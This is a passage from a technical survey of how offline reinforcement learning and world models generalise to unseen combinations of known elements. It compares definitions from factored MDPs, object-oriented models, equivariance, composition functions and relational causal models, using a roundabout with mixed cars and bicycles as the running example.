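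Each step (s, a, s′) of a perfectly stitched trajectory occurs in the dataset, and only the sequence is new. In an unseen combination, the state s itself is missing, so the dataset doesn't show what any action leads to there. Switching between two known behaviours may not be enough either. For example, if a car encounters a tree and a pedestrian together, its usual swerve around the tree could take it towards the pedestrian.

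Several recent diffusion planners are examples of stitching. A diffusion planner generates a whole trajectory by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. *Refining Compositional Diffusion for Reliable Long-Horizon Planning* (Lee, Luo and colleagues, 2026) builds long plans from overlapping short segments, using datasets in which no single segment leads from the start to the goal. The segments can be hard to join. If the data contain routes on both sides of an obstacle, one segment may go left and its neighbour right, and their average runs into the obstacle. If ten segments each went left or right at random, all ten would take the same side only once in 512 attempts on average. In practice the segments influence one another, so the share of valid plans falls more slowly than this as plans get longer. The paper's method steers generation away from averages that the model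 cannot reconstruct well after noise is added.

*Energy-based Compositional Diffusion Planning* (Sun, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem by penalising each segment for departing from what the model predicts between its two ends, then reducing the total penalty over the whole plan. Both methods aim for long plans whose individual segments look like training segments. Their success is therefore good evidence about stitching but little evidence about mixed traffic, where even a one-second segment would be unfamiliar.

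The maze experiment of Duan and colleagues is closer to these planners than the paper's terminology suggests. Their model generates the entire route at once, and they treat the route as a single state whose elements are three waypoints, so a new set of waypoints is by definition an unseen combination. But the agent passes the waypoints one after another, and at every moment it is in only one place, quite possibly one with many records. The roundabout and StarCraft experiments test combination within one moment better, because their elements are present together.

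### Unseen pairs of start and goal

In *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) argue that stitching is a form of combinatorial generalisation. They note that people use "stitching" for at least three abilities: finding a rare but better path by recombining pieces of data, improving on the policies that collected the data, and finding a path between two states that never occur in the same trajectory. Their definition concerns the last.

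Their counterexample has five states. One recorded policy goes from state 2 to state 3 and another from state 3 to state 4, but no trajectory visits 2 and later 4. A roundabout gives the same structure. Suppose half of the recorded drives enter from the west and leave to the north, half enter from the south and leave to the east, and all of them pass the same point P on the ring. The dataset does not say which driver made which record. Cloning all the drives together gives a policy β that mixes the drivers at each state:

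β(a | s) = Σₕ βₕ(a | s) · p(h | s)

Here βₕ is the policy of driver h, and p(h | s) is the probability that a visit to s came from that driver. At P both drivers are equally likely, so β takes each exit half the time. It visits every place as often as the recorded drives did, but a quarter of its drives go from west to east, and none of the recorded ones do. Ghugare and colleagues define combinatorial generalisation by comparing a goal-reaching policy's performance on the start-goal pairs that β produces with its performance on the pairs within recorded trajectories. More records would not close the gap, because even an infinite dataset would contain no drive that includes both west and east.

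In the formula of Netanyahu and colleagues, this is an out-of-combination problem because the current state (x₁) and the goal (x₂) are each familiar but have not been seen together. This matters for methods that imitate recorded actions and use a state reached later in the same trajectory as the goal. Such a method never trains on the input (west, east). Ghugare and colleagues found that two well-known methods of this type failed to stitch even with abundant data. They also found that some standard datasets that were supposed to test stitching contained the "unseen" pairs.

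The west-to-east case differs from mixed traffic because the data contain every step of the route. Q-learning can give the eastern exit a value and pass it back through P to the western entrance. Ghugare and colleagues obtained a similar effect for imitation methods by adding training examples in which they replace a goal with one from another trajectory that passes close by. Neither procedure helps when a bicycle follows a car, because no recorded step starts in such a state. West to east is best described as an unseen pair of state and goal, and mixed traffic as an unseen state.

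The two problems can nevertheless occur together. In one task from *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki et al., 2025), agents learn online to move all the boxes on a grid from one quarter of a square room to an adjacent quarter. They are then tested on moving the boxes to the diagonally opposite quarter. Two familiar moves in a row would be enough, but an agent may leave one box in the intermediate quarter and carry another ahead to the goal, which spreads the boxes over the room in a way that did not occur in training.

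Three boxes can be arranged in a 4-by-4 room in 560 ways. In 208 of these, all the boxes lie within two adjacent quarters, as they do throughout a direct transfer in training. The other 352 combine familiar box positions in ways the agent has not seen, unless it happened to produce them while exploring. Bortkiewicz and colleagues call a test *open* if efficient solutions are likely to leave the training support like this, and *closed* if all solutions can stay within it. They report that performance in the diagonal task fell rapidly as the number of boxes grew. Failure in an open test does not by itself show whether the agent was unable to stitch or unable to handle an unseen state along the way.

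### Missing from the dataset or from the environment

The scattered boxes and the mixed traffic are both unseen combinations, but an agent could have scattered the boxes during training. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, call a state reachable if some policy has a non-zero probability of encountering it in the training environment. A reachable state can be missing from a dataset because the dataset is too small or the recorded policy never visits it.

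| Why the state is missing | Example | More drives with the same policy | Drives with a more exploratory policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is rare, and the dataset is small | Three vehicles brake at once | Help | May help |
| The recorded policy avoids it | The agent is in the inner lane, but the recorded driver never changed lanes | Do not help | Help |
| The training environment cannot produce it | A bicycle among cars | Do not help | Do not help |

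Both remedies require collecting more data, so it helps to know the reason first. A few drives by a driver who changes lanes would help more here than a tenfold increase in drives by one who never does.

A combination is unseen when the dataset lacks it, but whether exploration could supply it depends on the environment. In the maze used by Duan and colleagues, an agent that wandered during data collection could have passed through the three test waypoints in one trip. Their statement that neither exploration nor more trajectories can reach unseen combinations is true of their roundabout, but it does not follow from their definition.

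Exploration may also help indirectly with states that the agent cannot reach during training. Weltevrede and colleagues illustrate this with a small cross-shaped world, where the agent has to move from the end of an arm to the centre. Each of the four training versions has its own starting arm and background colour. An agent that trains only on the best routes can learn to choose its action by the colour, which fails in a test with a white background. If it also visits the other arms, it sees every colour with every correct action, and only the position remains a reliable guide. In a world of four connected rooms, however, adding random steps to the training data improved performance in new layouts slightly but made the estimated values less accurate. Weltevrede and colleagues got better results by letting the agent explore at the start of each episode and learn from wherever it ended up.

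On the roundabout, exploration could break a similar accidental link, for example if the recorded driver always kept to the outer lane among bicycles, but not the link between the vehicles themselves.

That requires changing the training environment. *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You and colleagues, 2023) reports that increasing the diversity of the data, rather than its size, improved how all the offline methods tested performed in new environments. Kirk and colleagues likewise expect that extra samples soon stop helping, whereas even slightly more varied contexts can make a difference. A simulator that occasionally put one bicycle among three cars would add this kind of variety, and the test arrangements of two bicycles and two cars would still be unseen.

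## Other formal definitions of state composition

Researchers described states as combinations of parts long before Duan and colleagues did. Their definitions differ in what counts as a part. Mixed traffic is an unseen combination of known elements under some of these definitions, but under another it belongs to the same class as the tram.

### State variables and their parents

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical description of a task with states, actions and rewards, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2011), in *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs*, a paper that first appeared in 2003, trace the factored version to Boutilier, Dearden and Goldszmidt (1995), in *Exploiting Structure in Policy Construction*. A factored MDP describes the state by a set of variables X₁,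 …, Xₙ. The next value of each variable depends on only a few current variables, called its parents, so the transition probability is a product:

P(x′ | x) = ∏ᵢ P(x′ᵢ | uᵢ)

Here x′ᵢ is the next value of variable i, and uᵢ stands for the current values of its parents. Each action has its own model of this kind. The reward is a sum of terms, each depending on a few variables.

In the example that Guestrin and colleagues use, an administrator looks after four computers connected in a one-way ring. Each computer either works or has failed, which gives 16 states, as many as there are arrangements on the roundabout. The parents of a computer are its own current status and that of the computer before it. If nobody reboots it, its chances of working at the next step are:

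| | Computer before it works | Computer before it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| It works now | 0.95 | 0.475 |
| It has failed | 0.0475 | 0.0238 |

Suppose the records contain only steps that start with all four computers working or all four failed, like the training traffic of all cars or all bicycles. We can estimate 0.95 and 0.0238 from these records, but not the other two numbers. Records that start from a single mixed state, with two neighbouring computers working and the other two failed, would be much more useful, because all four cells of the table occur in that ring. If the computers share one table, enough records of this state would let us predict what happens in all 16 states. If each computer has its own table, enough records of the state's four rotations would let us do the same.

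A factored MDP shows which smaller combinations the data must contain, but it does not define an unseen combination, because it describes an environment and has no training distribution. On the roundabout, the variables are the kind, position and speed of each vehicle, and the parents of a vehicle's next speed include the kind and speed of the vehicle in front. The data contain no examples of a surrounding car behind a bicycle, which is the same gap as when the elements were pairs of vehicles.

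Even when each transition depends on only a few variables, the value of a state may depend on all of them. Guestrin and colleagues give the example of a factory where each production cell depends only on itself and its neighbours, yet a faulty cell early in the line can eventually affect the whole factory. Computing an exact solution can take exponentially long, so they approximate the value function as a sum of functions that each depend on a few variables.

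### Objects that belong to classes

The factored description can have a separate table for every variable. Diuk, Cohen and Littman (2008), in *An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, group objects into classes and define behaviour for each class. An object's state is a list of values for its attributes, and the state of the whole environment is the union of the states of its objects:

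s = ⋃ᵢ oᵢ.state

They illustrate this with a task in which a taxi picks up a passenger on a 5-by-5 grid with 26 walls. In a conventional MDP, a wall is a property of a particular location, and the agent must discover each one separately. In the object-oriented version, one rule covers every wall: driving north has no effect if a wall touches the taxi's north side.

Their algorithm, DOORMAX, learns such rules for deterministic tasks, where chance plays no part. It codes a situation as a string of 0s and 1s, one for each yes-or-no fact. Driving east moved the taxi one cell in both situation 1001001 and situation 1000001, so the algorithm writes the rule as 100*001, where the star means that the fact is irrelevant. (The fact in question is whether a wall touches the taxi on its west side.)

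We can apply this procedure to the roundabout by coding each car as 0 and each bicycle as 1, so that the training arrangements are 0000 and 1111. If an action had the same effect in both, the rule becomes \*\*\*\* and covers the other 14 arrangements without any data on them. If the effects differed, neither rule matches a mixed arrangement, and DOORMAX reports that it cannot make a prediction. It then assumes the highest possible reward to encourage the agent to try the action there, which an offline agent cannot do.

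The first inference depends on the assumption that each effect has a single condition, a list of facts that must all hold. Mixed traffic can easily violate this assumption. Vehicles of one kind travel at similar speeds, so they might all keep their speed in the training records. The rule would then predict that vehicles also keep their speed in mixed traffic, even though a car that comes up behind a bicycle has to brake.

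Classes also make it possible to compare scenes with different numbers of objects. Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2003), in *Generalizing Plans to New Environments in Relational MDPs*, approximate the value of a state by adding one term for each object, where all objects of a class share the same function:

V(s) = Σ_C Σ_{o in C} V_C(s[T_o])

The first sum is over classes and the second is over the objects in each class. s[T_o] is the part of the state that the term for object o depends on, such as the attributes of o and a few linked objects. The same function works when an object is added, because the sum gains a term. In experiments that included a strategy game with footmen and enemies, Guestrin and colleagues found that such functions transferred to much larger scenarios with little loss of performance.

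On the roundabout, if each term in the formula depends only on the kind of vehicle, the value with two cars and two bicycles is the average of the values with four cars and with four bicycles. Suppose entering at once has a 20% risk of a crash among cars and none among bicycles, so that it is worth 0.234 among cars and 0.542 among bicycles, as calculated earlier. The formula then gives 0.388 for entering mixed traffic, which is higher than the 0.342 for waiting. But if the nearest vehicle is a car, the risk may still be 20%, in which case waiting is better. Including each vehicle's position in its term could correct this mistake. Including the vehicle in front would allow for a car stuck behind a bicycle, but the training data contain no such pairs to learn the term from.

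### Swapping one object for another

Zhao, Kong and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Compositional Generalization in Object-Oriented World Modeling*, base their definition on a symmetry. A function f is equivariant to a change g if it does not matter which of the two comes first:

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

For example, let f predict the next image of a scene and let g replace a red block with a blue one. The prediction is equivariant if replacing the block and then predicting gives the same image as predicting and then replacing the block.

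Their Object Library is a family of environments in which each scene contains K objects from a library of N. The objects stay the same during an episode, but another episode may use a different set. A permutation σ of the library replaces objects with one another. For a learned transition model T̂, which gives the probability of the next state, the equivariance error is

λ = E |T̂(s′ | s, a) − T̂(σ·s′ | σ·s, σ·a)|

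where E is the average over transitions and permutations. Exact compositional generalisation means λ = 0. That alone does not make a model accurate, since one that predicted that nothing ever moves would also have λ = 0. The model must also predict the training scenes correctly, and every object in the library must have appeared in at least one of them.

Zhao and colleagues describe two ways to achieve this. The exact way gives the model a slot for each of the N objects in the library and makes its predictions equivariant to every permutation of them, which takes more computation as the library grows. The soft way uses only K slots, one for each object present, and learns which object and which action belong to each slot. They prove that the soft way is as good as the exact way if this matching is perfect. In practice, the model learns the matching from images and makes mistakes.

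Their soft model, HOWM (Homomorphic Object-oriented World Model), first separates an image into object slots, then matches each action to the object it controls, and finally predicts how the objects will move. The slots come out in a different order at each step, so during training the model uses the learned matching to put them back into a common order before comparing its prediction with what happened.

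The 2022 tests used two simple simulated worlds with five objects per scene. In Shapes, the commands for every object are north, south, east and west. In Rush Hour, each object is a car with a fixed orientation, and the commands are relative to it, so "right" moves a south-facing car to the west. The models trained on 100 scenes and predicted movements in scenes with other sets of objects. The score, mean reciprocal rank, is 100% if the prediction is always closer to the true next state than to any wrong candidate.

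With 20 objects in the library, the exact model scored at least 99.8% for predictions five steps ahead in both worlds. It used 8.1 gigabytes of memory in Shapes, and with 30 objects it exceeded the 10-gigabyte limit. HOWM needed 3.7 gigabytes with 20 objects and scored 75.1% in one world and 65.3% in the other. (The main text and the appendix disagree about which score belongs to which world.) A model with five slots but no way of matching actions to objects scored 32.2% in Shapes and 13.7% in Rush Hour, although it was almost perfect on the training scenes. Zhao and colleagues explain that it could memorise which action controlled which slot in each training scene, but that this did not help in new scenes.

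They also report results for a library of five objects, but these do not test unseen combinations because there is only one way to choose five objects from five. A library of 20 objects allows 15,504 combinations of five.

### When objects are not interchangeable

Duan and colleagues object that this definition requires different scenes to be isomorphic, meaning that relabelling the states and actions of one scene turns it into another. In their own tasks, each object has attributes that do not transfer to other objects. They also mistakenly group Zhao and colleagues with work that allows new elements in the test, even though every object in the library must occur in training.

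The objection is correct for a swap between a car and a bicycle. Cars on the roundabout can accelerate three times as fast as bicycles. A model with λ = 0 for this swap would have to predict the same gain in speed for both, so it would be wrong about at least one.

However, different behaviour does not always rule out an isomorphism. The cars in Rush Hour respond differently to the same command, but relabelling the commands removes the difference. Measuring a bicycle's distances in units a third as long would even make its acceleration match a car's. This would work if the bicycle and the car were on separate roads, but not if they shared one, because the gap between them would need two different lengths.

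The objection doesn't apply to swaps between two cars or between two bicycles, but these swaps don't help with mixed traffic. A library of four cars and four bicycles gives 70 scenes with four vehicles each, 36 of which contain two of each kind. One training scene contains all four cars, and the other contains all four bicycles. Swapping cars with cars and bicycles with bicycles leaves both scenes unchanged. Only swaps between a car and a bicycle could produce a mixed scene, and the objection rules those out.

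A designer could treat the kind of vehicle as an attribute and give it as an input to one transition function for all vehicles. The function could ignore the order in which the vehicles are listed, as Leurent and Mercat's driving network did. This would answer the objection, since the model would no longer have to treat a bicycle as a car. But the symmetry would then imply nothing about a car behind a bicycle, and the model would have to handle that case in some other way.

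### Components joined by a composition function

Linguists have a similar definition for sentences. Lin, Bouneffouf and Rish (2023), in *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications*, present the version that Montague proposed in 1970. If a grammatical rule F combines the expressions e₁, …, e_k, and m gives the meaning of an expression, the language is compositional when for every such rule there is a function G with

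m(F(e₁, …, e_k)) = G(m(e₁), …, m(e_k))

The meaning of the whole then depends only on the meanings of the parts and the rule that combines them. Wiedemer and colleagues use almost the same form for data. A function f of the latent vector has a compositional representation if

f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K))

Each component function φ_k processes one part on its own, and the composition function C joins the results. In the paper's example of two shapes on separate canvases, φ₁ and φ₂ draw the shapes and C lays one drawing over the other.

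Parts can affect each other only through C. Suppose the agent is waiting to enter the roundabout and needs to know when the next vehicle will arrive. Let φ_k be the time that vehicle k would take on an empty road, and let C be the smallest of these times. For a car and a bicycle 24 metres away in separate lanes, the times are again about one second and six seconds, so the formula gives one second. This is correct, and the agent can learn both times from single-kind traffic. Now put the car in the same lane as the bicycle and 24 metres behind it. The car would take two seconds on an empty road, so the formula gives two seconds, but unless the car can overtake, nothing arrives for six. To correct the formula, C would have to receive every vehicle's position and speed and compute which vehicles block others. C would then be computing nearly all of the answer, and learning about single vehicles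 would no longer be enough.

For a training distribution P and a test distribution Q, Wiedemer and colleagues require the same support in each slot:

supp P_{z_k} = supp Q_{z_k} for every k

The roundabout meets this requirement, since each traffic slot can hold a car or a bicycle in both training and test. But the equality is stricter than necessary. A test consisting only of the arrangement (car, bicycle, car, bicycle) would fail the requirement because its first slot never holds a bicycle. The paper's proof relies only on each part in the test having occurred in the same slot in training. The requirement is also too weak to define an unseen combination, because it holds when the training and test distributions are identical.

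To show how much a known composition function can help, they trained two neural networks to draw a pair of shapes from the true latent vectors. In every training image, one of the shapes had one of a few standard forms. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average. For an ordinary network, R² fell from 0.948 on combinations like those in training to −0.500 over all combinations. For a network with the correct composition function built in, it fell only from 0.957 to 0.951. A driving agent would have to work out the latent vectors and the composition function itself, unless a designer supplied them.

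### Known values for every factor

*AnyGoal*, a 2026 benchmark for world models, includes actions in the definition. It describes the state at time t by K factors, such as the position of a block or a robot's hand. Z_k is the set of values that factor k took at any time in training, and A is the set of recorded actions. The combination space is their product:

C^× = Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_K × A

The test states and actions must all lie inside C^×, but at least one state-action pair must not have occurred in training. Since a single new pair would satisfy this condition, the benchmark uses goals that lead the agent to many such pairs.

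The definition pools values over time but not over slots. If a driver stops only at the entrance, early in the drive, and reaches the exit only at the end, then zero speed and the exit position are both known, and stopping at the exit is an unseen combination. Because the definition keeps slots separate, it disagrees with Duan and colleagues' union over slots when the only training arrangement is a car ahead and a bicycle behind. The product is then {car} × {bicycle}, so a bicycle ahead counts as new. That suits slots with different roles, but the product is too strict when the order of the list is arbitrary, because a known vehicle becomes new by moving to another row.

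Including actions changes which cases count as unseen. Suppose the recorded driver used target speeds of 0 and 8 m/s among cars but 8 and 16 m/s among bicycles. The 16 arrangements and three target speeds give 48 combinations, and the training data contain four. Mixed traffic accounts for 42 of the other 44. The remaining two are 16 m/s among cars and 0 m/s among bicycles, where the states are familiar and only the action is untried. Untried actions in familiar states are the usual concern in offline reinforcement learning, but Duan and colleagues' definition does not count these two cases as unseen because it considers only states.

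For continuous factors, *AnyGoal* uses three checks to decide whether the test values are familiar. All of them must lie within the training range, at least 95% must be close enough to the training average, and at least 95% must have a density above that of the rarest 1% of training values. A speed in the gap between bicycles and cars, such as 14 m/s, would fail only the density check. A similar density estimate for whole state-action vectors then measures how much the test overlaps with the training data.

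The definition has a loophole because it includes only factors that vary during training. If a block is always grey in training, its colour is not a factor. If a roundabout has only cars in training, vehicle type is not a factor either, so a bicycle could appear in the test without violating the definition. A safer definition would include every factor that varies in either training or test.

### A familiar state and a difference

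With the anchors and differences of Netanyahu and colleagues, which turned a speed of 44 m/s into 24 + 20, the parts are not objects. A whole state s becomes

s = s₀ + Δ

where s₀ is the anchor and Δ the difference. The state is an unseen combination if s₀ and Δ each occurred in training but never together. A difference counts as having occurred if it separates two training states.

The approach works less well for mixed traffic. With 0 for a car and 1 for a bicycle, the training arrangements are (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1), and the only non-zero differences between them are (1, 1, 1, 1) and its negative. Getting from four cars to (0, 0, 1, 1) requires the difference (0, 0, 1, 1), which never occurred. The mixed roundabout therefore counts as a case of a new part, like the tram, rather than a new combination of known parts. Taking differences separately for each vehicle would solve this,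 but it would bring back the slots that the approach was meant to avoid.

Choosing the anchor is a further problem. Duan and colleagues point out that a method by Song and colleagues, which uses the closest training state, needs a distance between states. If the distance is the number of vehicles that differ, an arrangement of two cars and two bicycles is equally far from both training arrangements. The distance then gives no reason to treat the scene as car traffic with two exceptions rather than bicycle traffic with two exceptions.

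### Comparing the definitions

The definitions also differ in whether the number of objects may change. For object replacement, Zhao and colleagues suggest splitting an episode in two when an object arrives or leaves, then linking models for different numbers of objects, but they did not test this. A definition that allows the number to vary doesn't guarantee that a learner will work when it does. Lin and colleagues describe one set of robot policies that worked with new numbers of objects, and another study in which existing attention and graph networks did not.

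| Definition | Parts | Must the parts be known in advance? | Distance or isomorphism needed? | Actions included? | May the number of objects change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elements pooled over slots | Elements, such as kinds of vehicle | Yes | Neither | No | Up to a fixed maximum, with "null" for an empty slot |
| Factored MDP | State variables | Yes, with their parents | Neither | Yes | No |
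| Object-oriented or relational MDP | Objects in classes | Yes, with their classes | Neither, but objects in a class follow the same rules | Yes | Yes, between environments |
| Object replacement | Objects from a library | No, HOWM learns them from images | Isomorphism | Yes, separately for each object | No |
| Composition function | One component per slot | Yes, with the composition function | Neither | Only if an action is one of the components | No |
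| Product of known values | State factors and the action | Yes | Neither | Yes | No |
| Anchor and difference | A training state and a difference | No, but subtraction must make sense | Distance, if the anchor is the closest state | Not in the basic form | No |

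## When data can determine what happens at an unseen combination

Take a function f of two factors, each with the values 1 and 2, and suppose the data contain three of the four combinations:

| | Second factor is 1 | Second factor is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First factor is 1 | 2 | 4 |
| First factor is 2 | 3 | ? |

Every value of each factor is familiar, so the missing entry belongs to an unseen combination. If the factors' effects add, changing the first factor from 1 to 2 always adds 1, and f(2, 2) = 4 + 1 = 5. If they multiply, the same change always multiplies by 1.5, and f(2, 2) = 4 × 1.5 = 6. Both rules fit the data perfectly, and so does every rule of the form

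f(x, y) = x + 2y − 1 + c(x − 1)(y − 1)

The last term is zero in all three recorded cases, so c can be any number, and so can f(2, 2) = 5 + c. More records of the same three combinations would make the values 2, 4 and 3 more precise but would not narrow down c.

The right rule depends on what f measures. Delays add if a driver waits for one vehicle and then for another. The chances of getting past two vehicles safely multiply if the risks are independent. In both cases, the knowledge needed to choose the rule comes from outside the data.

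### An impossibility theorem

In *Relational Structural Causal Models*, Ejaz and Bareinboim prove a general version of this result for scenes made up of objects. A structural causal model has a mechanism for each variable, which is a rule that computes the variable from other variables and random noise. The relational version attaches variables to types of object, such as signals, pedestrians and cars, and uses the same mechanism for every object of a type, so it can describe scenes with different numbers of objects. A scene's skeleton lists its objects and their relations, such as which signal controls which car.

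For any such model M, some training skeletons and a new skeleton, the theorem is that there is always a second model M′ with the same distribution of observations as M for every training skeleton but a different distribution for the new one. Even unlimited data from the training scenes could not distinguish M from M′.

For any finite skeleton, there is a logical formula φ that is true only of that skeleton and of copies with the objects renamed. The proof takes φ for the new scene's skeleton and constructs M′, which is the same as M except that one of its mechanisms outputs random noise when φ is true. Provided the new skeleton is not a renamed copy of a training skeleton, a condition missing from the theorem's statement, φ is false in every training scene, so M and M′ differ only in the new scene. The argument does not depend on hidden common causes, which are the usual obstacle to causal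 conclusions.

No real driver consults a formula like φ, but Ejaz and Bareinboim also give an example with two ordinary rules. In the true model, a car should brake if any signal that controls it shows "walk" or any pedestrian in its path is crossing. One time in five, the driver does the opposite. In the training scene, no car has more than one signal. In the new scene, two signals control the same car. The rival model replaces "or" between signals with "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when an odd number of signals show "walk". With no pedestrian crossing, the chances that the car brakes are:

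| Signals showing "walk" | OR rule | XOR rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 of 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 of 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 of 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A learner that learned XOR would make no mistakes in training. In the new scene, when both signals indicate that the car should stop, it would predict that the car keeps driving 80% of the time.

Such a disagreement can be hard to spot in an average. In another of their examples, two pedestrians step in front of the car, and the rival model reverses the braking decision whenever both signals show "walk". Each signal shows "walk" 30% of the time, and both do 9% of the time. The overall chance of braking is 0.8 in the original model and 0.91 × 0.8 + 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.746 in the rival. These averages are close, but when both signals show "walk", the chance of braking is 0.8 in the original model and 0.2 in the rival.

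The theorem covers the roundabout only if we treat cars and bicycles as different types of object, so that two cars and two bicycles form a new skeleton. If "car" and "bicycle" are instead values of an attribute that every vehicle has, all 16 arrangements share one skeleton. Ejaz and Bareinboim treat this second case as a separate problem, involving new combinations of features rather than of objects, and do not study it. But the same construction works there, because we can define a rival model that behaves differently only when both kinds of vehicle are present.

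### Assumptions about causes

To get around the theorem, Ejaz and Bareinboim assume a causal graph that shows which attributes can affect each other and through which relation. Since cars share one mechanism, data on one car apply to any other car with the same inputs. For example, one car in the new scene has one signal and two pedestrians in its path. A car in the training scene has the same inputs, so we can copy its braking probabilities.

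The car with two signals has no such counterpart. But suppose the graph also specifies that the signals matter only through their OR, that is, whether at least one of them shows "walk". The two signals then reduce to a single yes-or-no input, and both of its values occur in training. The answer is 0.8, as in the table. This works because the assumption, rather than the training data, rules out XOR.

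They tested the approach with small neural networks, one per attribute, shared by all objects of the same type. The networks trained on 10,000 samples from each training scene, then estimated, for each of three cars in a new scene, the chance that it would brake if all the pedestrians in its path were made to cross. To make the task harder, the networks were not given the OR rule. Where the data and the graph determined the answer, their squared error was often about 100 times smaller than that of methods that did not use relations or causes. After training only on the scene without two-signal cars, the networks were inaccurate on the car with two signals, as the theory predicts. Adding data from another scene restored their accuracy.

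In a larger test, the networks trained on scenes of up to 50 objects remained accurate on scenes of up to 75. But each object had about as many neighbours as in training, so no mechanism had to combine more inputs than before. Leaving the link from signals to cars out of the graph greatly increased the error, while leaving out the link from signals to pedestrians made little difference.

The same paper proposes a way to check whether the data and the assumptions determine an answer. Training fits two copies of the model to the data while pushing one towards the lowest possible answer and the other towards the highest. If both copies still give the same answer, it is determined. For the table at the start of this section, two unrestricted models would give very different answers, two additive models would both give 5, and two multiplicative models would both give 6. Agreement therefore shows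 that the assumptions are strong enough to determine an answer, but they may still be wrong.

### Additive functions

The simplest useful assumption is that the function is additive:

f(z₁, …, zₘ) = f₁(z₁) + … + fₘ(zₘ)

*Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) gives a precise condition for predicting such a function at a new combination. It writes each combination as a one-hot code, which has a 1 for the value present in each slot and a 0 for every other value. In the opening table, the codes are 10 10 for (1, 1), 10 01 for (1, 2), 01 10 for (2, 1) and 01 01 for the missing (2, 2). The data determine f at the new combination if its code is a weighted sum of training codes with weights that add up to 1. Negative weights are allowed. The prediction is then the same weighted sum of the training values. Here

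01 01 = (10 01) + (01 10) − (10 10)

so f(2, 2) = 4 + 3 − 2 = 5.

For two factors, the paper credits Dong and Ma (2022) with a condition that can be drawn as a graph. The graph has a dot on the left for each value of the first factor, a dot on the right for each value of the second, and a line between two dots if the data contain that combination. If the lines connect all the dots into one piece, the data determine an additive function at every combination. In the opening table, three lines connect all four dots.

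In town C, where both vehicles are cars or both are bicycles, the drawing has two separate pieces. One line joins "car ahead" to "car behind", and the other joins "bicycle ahead" to "bicycle behind". We can add any number to the term for a car ahead and subtract it from the term for a car behind without changing either training value. This raises the prediction for a car ahead and a bicycle behind, and lowers the prediction for the reverse arrangement by the same amount. The data therefore determine only the sum of the two predictions. If driving is worth 10 with two cars and 6 with two bicycles, the two mixed arrangements are worth 16 together. Data from one mixed arrangement, such as a car ahead and a bicycle behind, would join the two pieces and determine the value of the other.

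### Four vehicles on the roundabout

Now suppose that a drive is worth 10 among four cars and 6 among four bicycles, and that the value is additive. Let dᵢ be the change in value when a bicycle replaces the car in slot i. The training data reveal only that

d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄ = −4

The arrangement (car, car, bicycle, bicycle) is worth 10 if the whole loss comes from slot 1, and 6 if it comes from slot 4. With d₁ = d₂ = 5 and d₃ = d₄ = −7, it is worth −4, far below anything in the data. So the data don't determine the values for mixed traffic, even if the function is additive. Three more arrangements, each with a single bicycle in a different slot, would give three of the changes, and the fourth would follow by subtraction. Five of the 16 arrangements would then be enough to predict the other 11.

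Drives with fewer vehicles would also help. If some slots could be empty, the value with two cars and two bicycles would be the value with only the two cars, plus the value with only the two bicycles, minus the value with an empty roundabout. A vehicle that is out of sight does not count as an empty slot, because in car traffic it is always a car and may soon reappear.

Without new data, we need a stronger assumption, such as that the slots are interchangeable. Each dᵢ is then −1, so a drive among k bicycles and 4 − k cars has value 10 − k, which is 8 for two bicycles. Guestrin and colleagues make the same assumption in their class-based value functions. Even if each vehicle's term also depends on its position and speed, the training data still determine the value, provided that all vehicles share the same function and that positions and speeds vary enough within each kind of traffic.

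A much more serious problem is that cars and bicycles may affect each other. Suppose each car–bicycle pair reduces the agent's reward by 1, for example because cars get stuck behind bicycles and block the agent. With k bicycles and 4 − k cars, there are k(4 − k) such pairs.

| Bicycles (k) | Additive value, 10 − k | Car–bicycle pairs, k(4 − k) | Value with a cost of 1 per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
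| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Two bicycles now give 4 rather than 8, which is worse than either kind of traffic in the data. The training data cannot determine the cost because neither training arrangement contains mixed pairs. A cost of 0.1 would fit the data equally well and give 7.6. A benefit of 0.5, perhaps because slow bicycles open gaps between the cars, would also fit equally well and give 10.

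If the cost is the same for every pair, data with one bicycle would be enough to estimate it. If groups of three vehicles also have their own effects, the agent would need data on two of the three mixed cases (one, two or three bicycles). If all four vehicles together have a further effect, it would need data on all three cases.

### Low-rank functions

Simchowitz, Gupta and Zhang (2023), in *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift*, study functions in which the factors can interact, but only in a limited number of ways:

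f(x, y) = u₁(x)v₁(y) + … + uᵣ(x)vᵣ(y)

Such a function is bilinear, or low-rank, and its rank r is the smallest number of terms that can express it. The multiplicative rule has rank one. Netanyahu and colleagues assume the same structure for their anchors and differences.

The values of f form a table M, with a row for each x and a column for each y. Splitting the rows into two groups and the columns into two groups gives four blocks. The data cover M₁₁, M₁₂ and M₂₁, and the learner must predict M₂₂. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that a bilinear form alone cannot be enough, since otherwise one could complete a whole table from a single entry. They also require M₁₁ to contain every feature that matters in M₂₂. For an ordinary table, this means that M₁₁ must have the same rank as M.

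Each row in the second group is then a weighted sum of rows in the first. If a matrix W contains the weights, then M₂₁ = W M₁₁ and M₂₂ = W M₁₂. When M₁₁ has an inverse, W = M₂₁ M₁₁⁻¹, and so

M₂₂ = M₂₁ M₁₁⁻¹ M₁₂

In the opening table, each block is a single number, and the formula gives 3 × ½ × 4 = 6. It cannot give the additive answer because an additive function generally has rank two, and a block with one entry has a rank of at most one. With more data, it can:

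| | y = 1 | y = 2 | y = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| x = 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
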